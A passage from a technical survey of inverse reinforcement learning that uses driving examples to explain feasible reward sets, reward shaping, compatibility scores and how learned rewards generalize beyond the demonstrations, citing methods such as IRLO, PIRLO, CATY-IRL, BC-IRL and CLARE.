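The batches still need the learner's own steps, since performance was worse when they contained only expert steps. The paper's likely explanation is that nothing then lowers the estimated values of states away from the demonstrations, so those estimates drift upward. The learner's own experience also helps it recover from mistakes. In a test where a random action replaced the learner's choice 20 percent of the time, behavior cloning ended up in states the expert never visited and did not recover, while the bootstrapped learner returned to the expert's path.

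### Classification and a few regressions

Guided cost learning and the learners that expert bootstrapping speeds up alternate between revising a reward and improving a policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) avoids this alternation by assuming a soft-optimal expert, whose action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). If a driver turns left 80 percent of the time and right 20 percent, the Q value of turning left must be higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

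The logarithm of the expert's policy, log π_E(a | s), is itself a reward function that fits the behavior perfectly. With this reward, every state has the same future value, because the value of a state for a soft-optimal agent is the logarithm of Σ exp(log π_E(a | s)), and that sum is 1. The agent can therefore ignore the future, and it chooses each action exactly as often as the expert does. Every other reward that fits has the form

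r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + c(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) c(s′)

for some function c of the state. The recorded behavior can't determine c, so the designer has to supply a normalization, a condition that the reward must satisfy in every state:

Σ m(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s)

Here m is a reference policy and g is a known function. For example, the designer might declare that doing nothing always earns zero. The method then has three steps:

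1. **Classification.** Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state. The logarithm of its predicted probability is û(s, a).
2. **Regression.** Start with Q̂ equal to zero. For each recorded step from s to s′, calculate û(s, a) − g(s) + γ Σ m(b | s′) Q̂(s′, b). Fit a new Q̂ that predicts these numbers from s and a, and repeat several times.
3. **Normalization.** Set the reward to r̂(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − Σ m(b | s) Q̂(s, b) + g(s).

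The regressions use the recorded next states instead of a model of the dynamics, so the learner never estimates one. It also doesn't search for an optimal policy, because the Q̂ in the second step is the value of following the reference policy, which is fixed in advance.

If the trip ends after the driver's turn, there is no future reward to account for, so fixing the reward for right turns at zero makes the reward for turning left 1.39. Requiring the two rewards to average zero instead makes them 0.69 for left and −0.69 for right. This choice doesn't affect comparisons between policies under the same dynamics, but it matters if the roads change, because the driver then reaches different states and the function c no longer cancels. A designer who wants to use the reward in a new environment must therefore choose a normalization that is true of the expert, although the data can't confirm that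 it is.

The later steps made the reward estimates more accurate in simulations with 1,000 short trajectories and five actions. The mean squared error of the reward was 0.37 for the full method, 1.17 for maximum entropy IRL and 3.40 for a baseline that used the logarithm of an estimated policy directly. The conditions favored the method because the simulated expert was exactly soft-optimal and the normalization was correct.

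The expert must have a nonzero probability of taking every action that the reference policy uses, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. Actions that the expert rarely takes also loosen the error bound. If the reference policy is to do nothing and the expert does nothing 1 percent of the time, the bound multiplies any error in the regressions by 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, it multiplies an error in the classifier by 910, even if both policies visit the same states equally often. If the reference policy is the expert's own, the two factors are 1 and 10.

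Using the expert's own policy requires knowing the average reward that the expert earns in each state. In a simulation with 20 actions, van der Laan and colleagues estimated this average from separate data on outcomes. With 100 extra trajectories, the error was 0.45, about the same as the 0.44 with a single reference action. With 5,000, it fell to 0.21.

The recordings must also cover the states that the reference policy would lead to. For example, if doing nothing at the wheel takes the car off the road, the recordings must include cars off the road. The error bound is an average over the states and actions in the expert's behavior, so it gives no guarantee for states the expert never visits. In those states, the reward depends on the classifier's prediction of what the expert would do, which is behavior cloning. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues,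 2026) relaxes the coverage requirement by pooling data from several agents, so an agent need not visit every state as long as others visit the ones it misses.

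## What do demonstrations leave undetermined about unvisited states?

Each method described so far returns a single reward function. In states the expert never visits, that reward depends partly on choices made by the designer or the algorithm, such as starting weights or a normalization. A small example shows which parts of the reward the demonstrations determine and which come from these choices.

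A driver reaches the same junction every morning. A left turn leads to A, where the trip ends. A right turn leads to B, and from B one road goes to C and another to D, where the trip also ends. The driver always turns left. Let a, b, c and d be the rewards for reaching the four places, and ignore discounting. If the driver is optimal, then

a ≥ b + max(c, d)

The recordings imply nothing more than this, even if there are infinitely many of them and the learner has a perfect map. The table shows four pairs of values for C and D, with a = 1 and b = 0.

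| Reward at C | Reward at D | Best total through B | Fits the left turns? | Best road from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4 | 0.5 | Yes | C |
| −4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | D |
| −4 | −4 | −4 | Yes | Either |
| 2 | −4 | 2 | No | C |

The driver's choice limits c and d to at most 1. It sets no lower limit on either, and it doesn't rank them.

A learner that starts at the junction turns left under any of the first three rewards. But if it starts in B and has inferred the first reward when the driver's true reward is the second, it drives to C and earns −4 instead of 0.5. More recordings from the junction can't prevent this mistake, but one recording of an optimal driver leaving B would.

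The example gives every place its own reward. If rewards instead depend on features that places share, the demonstrations can sometimes rank C and D. The commuter in the first section always took the ring road, which implies that a stop sign is at least as bad as a minute of driving. If the road to C takes one minute longer than the road to D but has one stop sign fewer, and the two are otherwise alike, the commuter must like C at least as much as D. If the road to C takes two minutes longer, the demonstrations don't determine the ranking. D is better if a stop sign is equivalent to between one and two minutes of driving, and C is better if it is equivalent to more than two.

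Demonstrations determine the ranking of two unvisited options, C and D, only if every weight vector that fits the demonstrations ranks them the same way. For linear rewards, the demonstrations favor C exactly when the features of C minus those of D equal a sum of nonnegative multiples of the differences μ_E − μ(π). In other words, the trade-off between C and D must be a combination of trade-offs that the expert has already made. If C has a feature that appears nowhere else, the demonstrations can't favor C, because that feature could be arbitrarily bad. If C and D each have such a feature, the demonstrations can't determine which is better.

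### Two definitions of the feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the expert's behavior is optimal. A learner that estimates the whole set can postpone choosing a single reward, which keeps the evidence separate from the algorithm's selection criteria.

Metelli and colleagues, who proposed this approach in 2021, required the expert to be optimal in every state:

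Q(s, π_E(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and following the expert's policy afterwards. Ng and Russell's condition from 2000 has the same requirement. To apply it in the example, the learner must know what the driver would do in B. If the driver would go to C, c must be at least d, which rules out the second row of the table, and if the driver would go to D, the first row is ruled out instead. The recordings are the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell which set is right.

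Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, ask for less. They require only that no policy earn more than the expert from the expert's usual starting states:

V(π_E) = max V(π)

where the maximum runs over all policies. Their setting has trips with a fixed number of steps, H, and an expert who always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. They prove that the new condition is equivalent to requiring that the expert's action be the best one in every state the expert reaches, whatever the expert would do in the states it doesn't reach. In the example, turning left must be at least as good as turning right both for a driver who would continue to C and for one who would continue to D. This gives the same limit of 1 on each, so the first three rows all belong to the set.

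The older set always lies inside the newer one, and the two are equal if the expert reaches every state. The newer definition is enough for a learner that will start where the expert started. It is less useful for a learner in B, because it does not rank C and D. Both sets include the reward that is zero everywhere.

### Rewards that certainly fit and rewards that might

Under the newer definition, the learner doesn't need to know the expert's action in B, but it still needs the dynamics of every action that some policy could reach, because it has to calculate the maximum of V(π). An offline learner has a fixed dataset and can't explore, so it may never see some of those actions. Lazzati and colleagues prove that neither version of the feasible set is learnable under such partial coverage, even from infinitely many trajectories.

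They assume that the learner has a second dataset, collected by following a different policy, which they call the behavioral policy. Its trajectories needn't be good, since the learner uses them only to find out which states actions lead to. Suppose the logs of other drivers show that the right turn leads to B and that one road from B leads to C. Nobody has driven the other road from B, which leads to D, so as far as the learner knows, it could lead anywhere on the map.

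Lazzati and colleagues define two sets that the learner can still find:

- The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every version of the dynamics that agrees with the data.
- The super-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under at least one such version.

With a = 1 and b = 0, a reward is in the sub-feasible set only if no place on the map is worth more than 1, because the unknown road might lead to the best place. A reward is in the super-feasible set if c is at most 1, because the road might instead lead to C. The reward with c = 0.5 and d = 3 is therefore in the super-feasible set but not in the sub-feasible set.

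The true feasible set always lies between the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets. Lazzati and colleagues also prove that these are its largest learnable subset and smallest learnable superset, respectively. The two sets differ only because of untried actions, and they are identical if the behavioral data include every action in every state.

### IRLO and PIRLO

Their first algorithm, Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data (IRLO), estimates both sets by treating the data as if they were complete:

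1. List the states in the expert's trajectories and note the expert's action in each.
2. List the state-action pairs in the behavioral data and estimate the probabilities of their next states by counting.
3. To test a candidate reward, plan backward from the last step twice. In one pass, every untried action leads to the best possible next state, and in the other it leads to the worst.
4. Put the reward in the sub-feasible set if the expert's actions are at least as good as all alternatives in the optimistic pass. Put it in the super-feasible set if they are at least as good in the pessimistic pass.

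Both sets are infinite, so the algorithm checks one reward at a time instead of listing them. Each check takes time proportional to HS²A for S states and A actions.

To measure the error in an estimated set of rewards, Lazzati and colleagues take the distance from each reward in the estimated and true sets to the nearest reward in the other set, and use the largest of these distances. The number of behavioral trajectories that IRLO needs grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error the designer will accept, but the number of expert trajectories doesn't depend on ε.

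The expert's data serve only to show which states the expert reaches and what the expert does there. The expert always acts the same way in a given state, so one visit is enough to show both. Once every reachable state has appeared, more expert recordings add nothing. The second section's bound on the number of runs needed to see every state is therefore the same whether the designer wants an error of 0.1 or 0.001.

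This advantage disappears without a second dataset, because the transition probabilities must then also be estimated from the expert's recordings. These probabilities are averages over random outcomes, so the factor 1/ε² returns. More recordings would also be needed if the expert didn't always choose the same action in a given state, since one visit would no longer reveal the whole policy there.

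With finite data, IRLO can wrongly accept or reject a reward. If chance outcomes in the logs make the road to C look worse than it is, IRLO may accept a reward under which the driver should have turned right. Pessimistic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data (PIRLO) guards against such errors by considering every version of the dynamics within a margin of error around the estimates, which is wider for actions with few observations. A reward enters the inner set only if it passes under all of these versions, and it leaves the outer set only if it fails under all of them. To keep the check fast, PIRLO lets the expert's route and its alternative each use a different version of the dynamics, even if the two versions couldn't both be true of one town. This can only shrink the inner set and enlarge the outer one, so the guarantee still holds.

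That guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the inner set contains only feasible rewards and the outer set contains all of them. It comes at the cost of more behavioral data. The bound gains a term that grows with H⁶, so doubling the length of a trip multiplies this term by 64. (Many practical offline algorithms apply pessimism to the reward or value itself, lowering it wherever data are scarce.)

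Lazzati and colleagues suggested using PIRLO to check rewards that other IRL methods produce, and tried this on recorded highway driving. The check has three possible results: the reward fits, it doesn't fit, or it's impossible to tell from the data. The reward with c = 0.5 and d = 3 would get the third result, however many times the other drivers repeated their usual routes.

### When the expert's recordings are the only data

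In many applications there is no behavioral dataset, only recordings of an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. Lazzati and colleagues show, in what they call a "bitter lesson," that every reward in the sub-feasible set must then give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in every state the expert visits.

For example, suppose a driver pays a toll of 2 to use a bridge because the free road leads to a detour that costs 5. The true reward is −2 for turning onto the bridge and 0 for turning onto the free road, and the −5 comes later, on the detour. A learner that has seen only the bridge doesn't know where the free road goes. It might lead to the same place as the bridge, which would make paying the toll a mistake. The true reward is therefore in the super-feasible set but not in the sub-feasible set.

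Under the rewards that are certain to fit the demonstrations, the driver never gives up immediate reward for a later benefit. The simplest such reward is 0 for the expert's action and −1 for every other action. Under these rewards, a planner that ignored the future would choose the same actions as the expert in every visited state, so IRL gains little over behavior cloning.

Even limited knowledge of the alternatives helps. Suppose the learner knows the dynamics of one other action in a visited state, and its next-state probabilities differ from those of the expert's action. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the sub-feasible set then includes a reward function that gives a higher immediate reward to the alternative than to the expert's action. Bootstrapping from a partial expert policy avoids the problem because it assumes the dynamics are known everywhere, but a learner with only a log of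 the expert's trips lacks that knowledge.

### Reward shaping

Another ambiguity remains even if the recordings cover every state and the dynamics are known exactly. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

This change is known as reward shaping, and Φ is called the potential. Along any trajectory, the learner subtracts each state's potential on entering it and adds it back on leaving, so only the starting state's potential remains. Every policy's value changes by that amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The function c in the classification method of van der Laan and colleagues is a potential of this kind.

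Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that shaping does not change a soft-optimal expert's policy. Shaping raises Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in s. The expert's action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), so the shared factor exp(Φ(s)) cancels when they are normalized. Kang also cites the converse, that two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy in every state differ only by shaping. Magnac and Thesmar proved this in 2002 for an equivalent model in economics.

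An expert who always acts optimally leaves more undetermined than this, because their choices show which action is better but not by how much. The commuter's choice of the ring road is consistent with a stop-sign penalty of 1 minute or 100 minutes.

Shaping and partial coverage have different effects on the learner in B. If B has a potential of 5 and every other place has a potential of zero, the reward for turning right at the junction falls by 5, and the reward for leaving B rises by 5 on both roads. This changes neither the totals for trips from the junction nor the ranking of C and D. Partial coverage allows d to be raised by itself, which can reverse that ranking.

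Shaping causes errors when the dynamics change. If roadworks later divert the left turn to B, the shaped reward adds 5 for leaving B without having subtracted 5 for entering it, so the learner overvalues the left turn by 5.

Economists usually remove this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. Kang cites a model of bus maintenance in which the anchor is replacing the engine, because the price of a new engine is known. With an anchor, the expert's policy and the dynamics determine every other reward, but an anchor can't make up for states missing from the demonstrations.

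Requiring the reward to depend only on the state also helps identify it in some environments, but not enough in this town, because the designer can subtract 3 from the reward at B and add 3 to the rewards at both C and D without changing any choice.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, keep the ambiguity but use a least-squares rule to choose one of the rewards that fit. They describe it as a standard representative of those rewards, so it shouldn't be mistaken for the expert's own. As in the method of van der Laan and colleagues, each of these rewards consists of the logarithm of the expert's policy, up to a scaling factor, and a potential-based shaping term. The logarithm is missing only in states without recordings, but no amount of data reveals the potential.

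In theory, a soft-optimal expert would eventually visit those states too, because it sometimes turns right. If its action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q(s, a)) and turning right is worth 10 less than turning left, it turns right about once in 22,000 trips. A driver who commutes 250 days a year would take about 88 years to make that many trips, so in practice B remains unvisited.

### Why the exact set is out of reach in large state spaces

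The bounds for IRLO and PIRLO grow with the number of states and actions in the data, which is a problem for a map with 100 million road segments. Theorists often start on large state spaces with the linear Markov decision process, in which the same d features determine both the reward and the dynamics:

R(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ and P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′)

The learner knows φ but not θ or μ. Earlier sections assumed linear rewards, which require only the first equation. The second is easier to picture if the features of each action are proportions that add up to 1. Each feature then represents a typical pattern of movement, such as free-flowing traffic or a jam, and each action is a mixture of these patterns.

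This makes planning much easier. Substituting both equations into the formula for Q, without discounting, gives

Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) · [ θ + Σ μ(s′) V(s′) ]

where V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. The expression in brackets is a list of d numbers that is the same for every state and action. A planner can therefore learn d numbers per step, however many states there are.

But *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* shows that the same structure doesn't make the feasible set easy to learn. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) give a simple proof in *Reward Compatibility*. Suppose a task lasts one step and can start in any of S states, each with two actions. A single feature equals 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so their rewards are θ and 0, with θ between −1 and 1. If the expert takes the first action in every state, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert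 takes the second action in one state and the first in all the others, both actions must be equally good, so θ must be 0.

A learner that hasn't seen the expert in every state can't rule out such an exception, so it can't tell whether the feasible set is a whole interval or a single point. It needs at least S observations of the expert, even if it can choose which states to observe. For the road map, this would mean 100 million observations.

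The difficulty comes from the expert's policy, because the linear structure restricts only the rewards and the dynamics. If the learner already knows that policy, *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* gives an algorithm that learns the feasible set without dependence on the number of states, S.

Lazzati and colleagues extend the negative result to experts who may fall short of the optimum by an amount between L and U. Judging by their formulas, this version seems to matter less in practice. With 1,000 equally likely states and an expert who may lose up to 0.1, θ can lie between −0.1 and 1 if there is no exception, and between about −0.1001 and 1 if there is one. The learner still can't tell which set is correct, but the two differ by only about 0.0001. Under the original definition, the set jumps from an interval to a point because the expert is allowed no error.

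In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) look for a single good reward instead of the whole set. They allow infinitely many states and actions but assume that the dynamics and the reward change smoothly. The optimality condition then becomes an infinite list of linear constraints. To make the problem small enough to solve, the learner restricts the reward to combinations of chosen functions and enforces only a random sample of the optimality constraints. It also adds a constraint that rules out trivial solutions, such as a reward of zero. They prove that the result is probably close to optimal. They too define optimality from the usual starting states, so the recordings still don't rank C and D. Any ranking in the learner's answer comes from the chosen functions and the extra constraint.

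### Scoring rewards by compatibility

If a reward makes the expert almost optimal, it seems wrong to reject it as firmly as one that makes the expert's behavior absurd. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* therefore replaces the yes-or-no test with a score, which *Reward Compatibility* develops further:

C(R) = max V(π) − V(π_E)

where both values use the candidate reward R. The score is how much the expert loses by not following the best policy for R. A lower score means a better fit, and the feasible set consists of the rewards with a score of zero.

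Lazzati and colleagues illustrate the score with an expert who chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another gives the muffin 0 and keeps the other two values the same. Neither is in the feasible set, because both make the cake the best choice. But the first scores 0.01 and the second scores 1, so the first is a much better account of the expert's choice.

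The score can't rank the options that the expert rejected. If the first candidate's values for cake and soup were swapped, its score would still be 0.01. Likewise, the first three rows of the table for C and D all score zero. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* states that compatibility has the same limits as the feasible set in identifying the true reward, and that only further information, such as stated preferences, can overcome them.

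The score is, however, stable. One unusual action by the expert in a rare state changes it only slightly, so the learner doesn't have to observe every state. The algorithm CATY-IRL (short for Compatibility for IRL) calculates the score in two stages. It first explores the environment without using a reward, until it can plan well for any reward it is given later. Then, for each candidate reward, it estimates the best possible value by planning and the expert's value by averaging over the recordings. The designer accepts the candidate if the difference between these two values is below a chosen threshold.

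The table gives upper bounds on the data needed to estimate the scores of all rewards to within ε with probability 1 − δ, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Expert trajectories | Exploration runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for every state and action | H³SA log(1/δ) / ε² | H³SA (S + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
| Linear reward, general dynamics | H³d log(1/δ) / ε² | H³SA (S + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
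| Linear Markov decision process | H³d log(1/δ) / ε² | H⁵d (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² |

Neither number in the last row depends on the number of states. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* proves that the number of exploration runs in the first row is the lowest possible, up to logarithmic factors. It proves no matching lower bound for linear Markov decision processes.

Unlike IRLO, CATY-IRL needs more expert trajectories as the required accuracy increases, because it averages the expert's returns instead of only recording the expert's actions. The number is manageable if the designer has only a few rewards to check. For example, the proof in *Reward Compatibility* requires about 880 trajectories of 50 steps each to check one candidate reward with values between 0 and 1, with an ε of 5 and a 95 percent guarantee.

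These bounds assume that the learner can explore. With a fixed dataset, Lazzati and colleagues prove that the score isn't learnable either, so they replace it with two scores, the best and the worst that any dynamics consistent with the data would give. For the reward with c = 0.5 and d = 3, the unknown road from B makes the difference. If it leads to C, the driver loses nothing by turning left, and the score is 0. If it leads to D and no other place is worth more, the driver loses 2. Rewards with a worst score of zero form the sub-feasible set, and those with a best score of zero form the super-feasible set. (*Reward Compatibility* prints this relationship the wrong way round.)

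Accepting worst scores above zero also softens the "bitter lesson." The true reward of the driver who pays a toll of 2 has a worst score of at least 2, because the free road might lead to the same place as the bridge. To accept that reward, the designer needs a threshold of at least 2, but such a threshold also admits many rewards that fit the driver's choices badly.

The offline version of the algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, estimates both scores, but its guarantee applies only to small state spaces. The number of behavioral trajectories it needs to score all rewards grows with the number of states and with 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest state-action pair that the behavioral policy can reach at any step. If the policy can reach a million pairs at one step, 1/p is at least a million. Assuming a linear Markov decision process doesn't help, because the definitions of the best and worst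 scores depend on a list of exactly which pairs the data cover. Lazzati and colleagues leave the combination of fixed data and a large state space to future work.

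## Can a learned reward be trusted away from the demonstrations?

A neural network that represents a reward function assigns a value to every state, including states where the demonstrations leave the reward undetermined. In an example from *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots that encounter new objects, a reward network trained on demonstrations with a paintbrush may assign an arbitrary value to a state with molding clay, even if the clay has the same function in the task. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this problem the reward extrapolation error in *CLARE*.

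Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset without trying any actions, has a similar problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a learner can give values that are far too high to actions missing from the dataset, because no data exist to correct them. A learner that can act will try such an action, get less reward than it predicted and lower its estimate. Acting helps less in IRL, because a learner that drives across the river finds out where the roads go but not whether the driver would have liked being there.

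Some researchers train the reward to give useful guidance beyond the demonstrated states. Others assume it will be unreliable there and keep the learner close to the data.

### Rewards that peak at the demonstrations

Maximum entropy IRL raises the reward along the demonstrated trajectories and lowers it along the learner's own. A flexible network with no hand-designed features can easily do this by giving demonstrated states a high reward and all other states a low one. Such a reward is enough to imitate the expert from the expert's usual starting points.

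*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a point that moves across a plane toward a goal in the center. The learner received four demonstrations of five steps each, one from each corner. The maximum entropy methods learned an X-shaped reward, high along the four demonstrated paths and low between them. This reward doesn't indicate which way a point should move if it starts between two arms of the X.

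BC-IRL judges a reward by the policy that it produces. Each round has two levels:

1. The inner level runs the current policy, scores the states it visits with the current reward, and improves the policy by a gradient step.
2. The outer level compares the improved policy with the expert's actions in the demonstrated states. It then works out how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy step, and adjusts the reward to reduce the mismatch.

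In symbols, let θ be the policy's parameters, ψ the reward's parameters, α the step size and J the policy's expected return under the current reward. The inner level computes

θ′ = θ + α ∇J(θ; ψ)

and the outer level changes ψ to reduce the average of (π_θ′(s) − a)² over the expert's recorded states s and actions a.

For example, suppose the policy is a single number, the distance it moves toward the goal at each step. It is now 0.2, while the expert moves 1. The reward is ψ per unit of progress, so the inner step adds αψ to the policy. If α is 0.1 and ψ is 2, the policy rises to 0.4 and the squared mismatch is 0.36. If ψ were 2.1, the policy would rise to 0.41 and the squared mismatch would be about 0.348, so the learner raises ψ.

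The inner step uses the reward in every state the policy visited while exploring, so the outer step also adjusts rewards away from the demonstrations. But the mismatch is measured only in demonstrated states, so the demonstrations affect the reward elsewhere only through that reward's effect on training. Many reward functions could still train the same policy. Which one BC-IRL learns depends partly on its design, including a smooth network and a reward that depends on the state alone.

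### How far the BC-IRL reward generalized

Szot and colleagues froze each learned reward and used it to train a new policy from scratch, with starting positions that didn't overlap with the original ones. The policy trained on the BC-IRL reward ended at an average squared distance of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.36 for maximum entropy IRL with an exactly computed normalizer, 0.53 for adversarial IRL (AIRL), and 1.60 for guided cost learning. AIRL trains a classifier to tell the expert's states from the learner's and derives a reward from it. The experiment used only three random seeds, and the standard errors for exact maximum entropy IRL and AIRL were larger than their averages.

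With three times as much training, AIRL's policy also got within 0.08 of the goal, because all four arms of the X meet at the center. The two rewards were highest in roughly the same place but differed in how well they guided the policy there. As with reward shaping, two reward functions can favor the same behavior while one makes it much easier to find. So this test measures how well a reward guides learning at least as much as whether the reward is correct.

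On a version of the task with an obstacle, BC-IRL did barely better than exact maximum entropy IRL, with an error of 0.79 (standard error 0.65) against 0.83. A simple hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal did better than the one BC-IRL learned.

The results were clearer for a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to bring its tip within 10 centimeters of a goal in 20 steps. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a cube with 0.2-meter sides. Szot and colleagues then drew goals from larger cubes.

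| Side of the test cube | Share of its volume in the training cube | Success, BC-IRL reward | Success, AIRL reward | Success, behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 51% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 0.40 m | 13% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 0.55 m | 5% | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

The two IRL methods scored about the same as before, at 0.78 and 0.34, when the largest test excluded the entire training region. With only five demonstrations, BC-IRL still succeeded 69 percent of the time in the largest cube.

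The comparison with behavior cloning is somewhat unfair, because the IRL policies practiced in the new setting and the cloned policy did not. The BC-IRL policy from the original training succeeded in 48 percent of the hardest trials without practice, and practicing on the learned reward added 28 percentage points. AIRL's original policy succeeded in 38 percent, and a new policy that practiced on AIRL's reward did slightly worse.

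In a third task, three robot fingers with nine joints in total had to reach their goals after a single five-step demonstration. BC-IRL's error was about half AIRL's for all three ranges of new starting positions.

All of these are reaching tasks, where one simple preference, being close to the goal, applies everywhere, so a reward that extends smoothly from the demonstrations is likely to be right. None of the tasks has a region that the expert would avoid for a reason absent from the demonstrations, such as bridges for the driver who fears them but was recorded only on roads without them.

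More recently, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) try to transfer rewards in *ConTraIRL* by training one network to represent the dynamics and another to represent the goal, so that the learner can combine dynamics from one task with a goal from another. They report successful transfer to new combinations in simulated robot tasks, using limited data from the new task. Extending a reward to new combinations of familiar dynamics and goals is easier than extending it to a goal or hazard that no demonstration includes.

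### Planning less far ahead

A long planning horizon can also cause overfitting. If a learner considers rewards far in the future, it can explain almost any demonstrated action by assigning a suitable reward to some later state. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) studied whether a learner with few demonstrations should use a smaller discount factor than the expert's.

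Let γ₀ be the expert's discount factor, γ the learner's, N the number of recorded state-action pairs and R_max the largest possible reward. Let |Π| be the number of policies that are optimal for some allowed reward under γ. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's loss of value in any state is at most

2R_max / (1 − γ)² · √( ln(|S||Π|/δ) / 2N ) + R_max (γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

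The first term comes from estimating the reward with limited data and grows with γ. The second comes from planning with the wrong discount factor and is zero when γ equals γ₀. An intermediate γ may therefore be best.

The bound is too loose to determine that value. If γ₀ is 0.99 and the learner uses 0.9, the second term alone is 90 times the maximum reward, while no policy could lose more than 100 times that reward.

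The argument also depends on which rewards the learner may use. Xu and colleagues count a single optimal policy when γ is zero and, under certain conditions, at least |S|(|A| − 1)^(|S|−1) as γ approaches 1. The count of one holds only if the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed in advance. If the learner can assign a reward of 0 to any one action in each state and −1 to the others, every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward even when γ is zero. In that case, shortening the horizon reduces IRL to copying the demonstrated actions and doesn't make the set of possible policies any simpler.

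The experiments used 10-by-10 grids with four goals, 15-by-15 grids with six goals, and two tasks in which the reward depended on nearby objects. The true discount factor was 0.99. Xu and colleagues ran maximum entropy IRL and a linear programming method based on Ng and Russell's, with ten environments for each task. They knew the expert's full policy, so they could count the states where the learner chose a different action, including states missing from the data. This count tests the learner's behavior in unvisited states more directly than total return does.

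For both methods, the best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks. With limited data, the number of wrong actions fell and then rose as the discount factor increased. But for the linear programming method, the best discount factor was high with very little data, lower with a moderate amount, and higher again with more. Xu and colleagues explain that a learner with very few demonstrations needs a long horizon to infer what the expert would do in nearby states. Shortening the horizon therefore helps least when the demonstrations cover the least of the state space.

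In practice, a designer doesn't know the best discount factor. Xu and colleagues tried 20 values, fitted a reward with each one on 80 percent of the recorded pairs, and chose the value that best predicted the rest. This did almost as well as choosing with knowledge of the expert's action in every state.

That success may not carry over to a commuter's log. The proof assumes that every state is equally likely to appear in the data, so the gaps are scattered at random, but a commuter's log is missing whole districts. Testing on held-out pairs from the same commute can't show that a discount factor works badly in those districts.

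### Why keep close to the expert?

If the goal is only to do as well as the expert, the learner may not need a good reward away from the demonstrations. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument with a tree where the agent goes left or right at each step. The expert always goes left, and only the leftmost endpoint has a reward. While it is still learning, an IRL method may mistakenly reward another endpoint too. A tree with 20 steps has about a million endpoints, and an ordinary learner may have to search most of them to find the rewards.

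The expert never goes right in the demonstrations, so a pessimistic learner gives that action the lowest possible value and goes left at once. The expert's own policy stays near the data, so ignoring policies that don't doesn't prevent the learner from matching the expert.

Wu and colleagues built this idea into a method that uses conservative Q-learning (CQL) for the planning step. CQL is a pessimistic offline reinforcement learning algorithm that lowers the values of actions missing from the data. The learner still runs its policies in the environment and adds the results to its data, so it can learn to recover from small mistakes. The researchers compared CQL with an ordinary algorithm that also had the expert's steps in its replay buffer, counting the rounds needed to reach 90 percent of the expert's performance and stay there for five rounds.

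| Simulated robot | Ordinary algorithm | With CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 148 | 99 |
| HalfCheetah | 92 | 48 |
| Walker2d | 597 | 107 |
| Ant | 113 | 52 |

Pessimistic algorithms did not always help. One reduced the number for Walker2d to 6 but raised it to 180 for HalfCheetah. In a hard-to-explore maze, the CQL version reached 97 percent of the expert's performance, compared with 74 percent for behavior cloning and 21 percent for the ordinary algorithm.

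These experiments test how quickly a learner can match the expert at the expert's own task. They support pessimism as a way to reduce exploration, but they don't test what the learned reward implies about states the expert never visited.

### CLARE: which data deserve a high reward?

Pessimism has a different purpose when the learner can't act in the environment. CLARE, a method for this case, uses a small set of expert steps, a set of lower-quality steps from other sources, and a dynamics model estimated from both. In the driving example, the lower-quality steps could be logs of other drivers, from which the learner can find out where the roads lead even if those drivers don't drive well.

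Each round updates a policy inside the estimated model and then changes the reward r to reduce

Z · E_model[r] − E_expert[r] − E_all[β r] + Z · ψ(r)

The first average is over steps that the policy takes in the model, the second over the expert's steps, and the third over all recorded steps. The function ψ keeps rewards small, and Z is 1 plus the average of β. The update lowers rewards where the simulated policy goes and raises them on the expert's steps. The weight β sets how much extra each recorded step counts. If every β is zero, the method is ordinary maximum entropy IRL in an estimated model.

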